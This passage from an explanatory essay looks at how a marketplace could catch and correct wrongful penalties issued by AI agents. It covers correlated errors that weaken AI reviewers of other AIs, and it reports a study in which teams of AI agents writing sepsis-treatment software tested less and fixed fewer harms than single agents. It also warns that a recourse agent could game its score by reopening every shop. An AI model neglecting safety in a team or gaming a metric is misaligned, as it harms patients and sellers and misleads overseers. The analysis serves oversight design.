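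effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, even 100 judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

The correlation also matters when there are only two models. Suppose one model reviews another's decisions, and each misjudges 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, the second model would repeat 10% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.21, it would repeat about 29%. The review would still be useful because it would catch the other 71%, but it would miss nearly three times as many mistakes as the marketplace would expect from the second model's error rate.

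A reviewer model from another developer should make somewhat more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, but also between models that are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Upgrading both models could therefore reduce the total number of mistakes while making the remaining ones harder for the reviewer to catch.

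Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when the researchers warned them about its suspected weaknesses. Combining the two kinds brought only small gains. Some of these shared errors may reflect unclear grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters rather than a failing common to the models.

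*Great Models Think Alike* describes an affinity bias, in which AI judges favour models similar to themselves. A model that reviews its own decision is the extreme case. A fresh copy of the marketplace's agent is therefore a poor independent reviewer, even if it has never seen the case.

These studies mainly tested how models score answers and other text. In an appeal, new evidence such as the lamp shop's original photo file could change even the same model's conclusion. The marketplace should still use another developer's model for the appeal and hide the first agent's verdict from it, so that it has to weigh the evidence itself.

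A cautious rule would let the second model grant appeals but leave every refusal to a person. This saves less work than it seems to. Suppose 10,000 sellers appeal, 2,000 of them with good reason, and the error rates above apply. The model would correctly grant about 1,420 appeals and wrongly grant about 630, leaving nearly 8,000 for people to review.

The marketplace could instead have the model sort the queue, so that human reviewers first see the appeals most likely to succeed. If the model wrongly ranks an appeal low, the seller waits longer but still gets a human review. Sorting doesn't shorten the queue, so the marketplace still needs to hire enough reviewers.

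### Naming one agent as responsible

Large marketplaces may have separate agents for suspensions, payments, emails and appeals. When the lamp shop wins its appeal, each agent might finish its own task and assume that another will deal with the sister's shop. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of diffusion of responsibility occurs among AI agents.

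*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. The new tests built on that work. In one, agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each, with the other 73 costing $500 each, would bring the average to $1,445.

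Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the software. They ran each setup about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models.

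The teams tested the finished software less often than the single agent did, so they discovered fewer problems, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they discovered. Across all five models, the single agent caught more of the cases than the team, by about 24 percentage points. That gap shrank to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

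This is good but not conclusive evidence of diffusion of responsibility. The researchers didn't randomly assign which runs included a test or a fix. They also told the AI that labelled the agents' behaviour beforehand how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager raised the gain to about 32 points and gave the most reliable results across models. Telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did peer review or sending all concerns to the manager.

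The results were less clear for software that recommends news articles. The team's safety score was only 3 points below the single agent's with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points below with the other models. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference. In a third set of tests, where teams wrote consulting proposals, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the Claude Opus 4.1 team's ethics score above the single agent's.

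All the models came from Anthropic, and no test involved appeals or wrongful penalties. Still, the marketplace could easily try the same arrangement by naming one agent as recourse lead. It would give that agent access to all the systems a suspension affects and a written definition of a complete correction. The agent couldn't close the lamp shop's case while the sister's shop was still suspended. A human manager would remain accountable for missed deadlines.

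The sepsis score measured only the share of sick patients whom the software caught, so software that treated everyone would have scored 100%. Similarly, if the marketplace judged a recourse lead only by how many penalties it undid, the lead could score well by reopening every shop. Its score must therefore fall when it undoes a correct penalty, and large payouts should still need a person's approval.

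### How many mistakes the process would correct

Suppose the marketplace's agents take 400,000 actions against sellers in a year and 20,000 are wrong. Sellers appeal 10% of the wrong actions. The marketplace admits 80% of those mistakes and reverses 90% of the ones it admits:

20,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 1,440

Appeals alone therefore correct about 7% of the mistakes. If a search then finds and corrects 60% of the remaining 18,560, it adds 11,136 corrections, for a total of 12,576, or 63% of all mistakes. The next table shows results with one or two of these assumptions changed at a time.

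| Assumption changed | Corrected by appeals alone | Corrected with the search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,440 (7%) | 12,576 (63%) |
| Sellers appeal 20% of wrong actions | 2,880 (14%) | 13,152 (66%) |
| The marketplace admits and reverses every appealed mistake | 2,000 (10%) | 12,800 (64%) |
| The search corrects only 30% of the rest | 1,440 (7%) | 7,008 (35%) |
| The search corrects 90% of the rest | 1,440 (7%) | 18,144 (91%) |

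Even a perfect appeal system would correct only 10% of the mistakes if 10% were appealed. Improving the search for similar cases makes a far bigger difference here, but only if mistakes occur in groups. If an admitted mistake triggers the search, the marketplace has to admit at least one mistake from each group. Each wrong action has an 8% chance of leading to an admission (10% × 80%). If these chances are independent, the marketplace would admit at least one mistake in 57% of groups of ten and 98% of groups of 50. When a mistake affected just one seller, a search would find no similar cases even if the marketplace admitted it.

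The chances may not be independent. If every reviewer works from the same faulty instruction, they may refuse all the appeals in a group of 500 mistakes, and no search will start. So 60% is optimistic for a marketplace that searches only after an appeal succeeds. Random audits would help it find groups of mistakes that appeals miss.

The search also finds actions that were correct, so the marketplace might have to look through a much longer list of suspicious cases to correct 11,136 mistakes. The next table compares reversing every action on the list with having people review each case. The reviewers wrongly reverse 5% of the correct actions.

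| Share of the list that is wrong | Cases on the list | Correct actions undone if all are reversed | Correct actions undone after individual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13,920 | 2,784 | 139 |
| 50% | 22,272 | 11,136 | 557 |
| 20% | 55,680 | 44,544 | 2,227 |

If only 20% of the list is wrong, reversing everything undoes four correct actions for every mistake it corrects. Individual review avoids most of that harm, but at five minutes per case it takes about 4,640 hours. Reviewers would also miss some mistakes. If they missed 5%, the total number corrected would fall from 12,576 to about 12,020, still more than eight times as many as appeals alone would correct.

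Appeals can undo correct actions too. If 8,000 rightly penalised sellers appeal and reviewers wrongly side with 5% of them, the reviewers undo another 400 correct actions. A marketplace that published only its 12,576 corrections would omit these mistaken reversals.

### Testing the process with planted errors

The marketplace could measure many of these rates by planting errors it already knows about. It might run the test like this:

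1. Build a copy of the marketplace with invented sellers and stand-ins for the payment company, the warning service and buyers' email accounts.
2. Introduce known faults, such as a wrong photo on the counterfeit list, an ambiguous instruction or two unrelated shops with the same bank details.
3. Let the agents act, and record which penalties are wrong and what a complete correction of each would involve. Include correct penalties that look similar.
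4. Appeal one in ten of the wrong penalties, in messages ranging from clear to confused. Leave the rest for the search to find.
5. Have the usual reviewers and agents handle the cases without telling them where the faults are. When the deadlines have passed, compare every system with the recorded answers.

Suppose the test includes 300 wrong suspensions.

| Result | Number | Share of planted errors |
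|---|---|---|
| Traced | 180 | 60% |
| Reversed | 165 | 55% |
| Reversed, with all other effects repaired | 120 | 40% |
| Reversed and repaired on time | 90 | 30% |

A manager who counted only reopened shops would report 55%, but just 30% of the sellers would have received a full correction on time. To explain the gap between 165 and 120, engineers would look for effits that nobody repaired, such as fraud reports that are still active. If the process also reversed 15 of 300 correct suspensions, its wrongful reversal rate would be 5%.

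The number of different faults matters more than the number of suspensions. If the 300 errors were independent, the margin of error for the 60% would be about 5.5 percentage points. But suppose they come from 12 faults that each affected 25 shops, and the search finds either every shop affected by a fault or none. The test then has only 12 independent results, and the margin is about 28 points. Planting 100 faults with three cases each would be much more informative, though a few larger groups are still useful for testing how the process handles large numbers of cases.

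Planted errors can also test an AI reviewer. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate AI judges' accuracy and identify their shared mistakes. The marketplace could give both of its models cases with known answers and count how often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes. If the second model repeats 29% of those mistakes when its own error rate is 10%, the marketplace should rerun the test after every model upgrade.

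The test can't measure how many real errors exist, because engineers can only plant faults they have thought of, and these may be unusually easy to find. For example, a search might find 60% of the planted errors and 900 real ones. If it also found 60% of the real errors, there are 1,500 in total (900 ÷ 0.6). If it found only 30% of them, there are 3,000.

Invented sellers also can't show how real people would respond. A real seller might give up out of fear of the accusation, misunderstand the notice, or lose their premises while they wait. Testers can check whether the marketplace sent compensation, but they would have to ask someone who lost a business whether the amount was enough.

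Managers might also behave differently when the sellers are real rather than invented, because refunding 5,000 of them could ruin a manager's budget. The marketplace therefore also needs to audit a random sample of real penalties and check that the people it wrongly penalised were paid.
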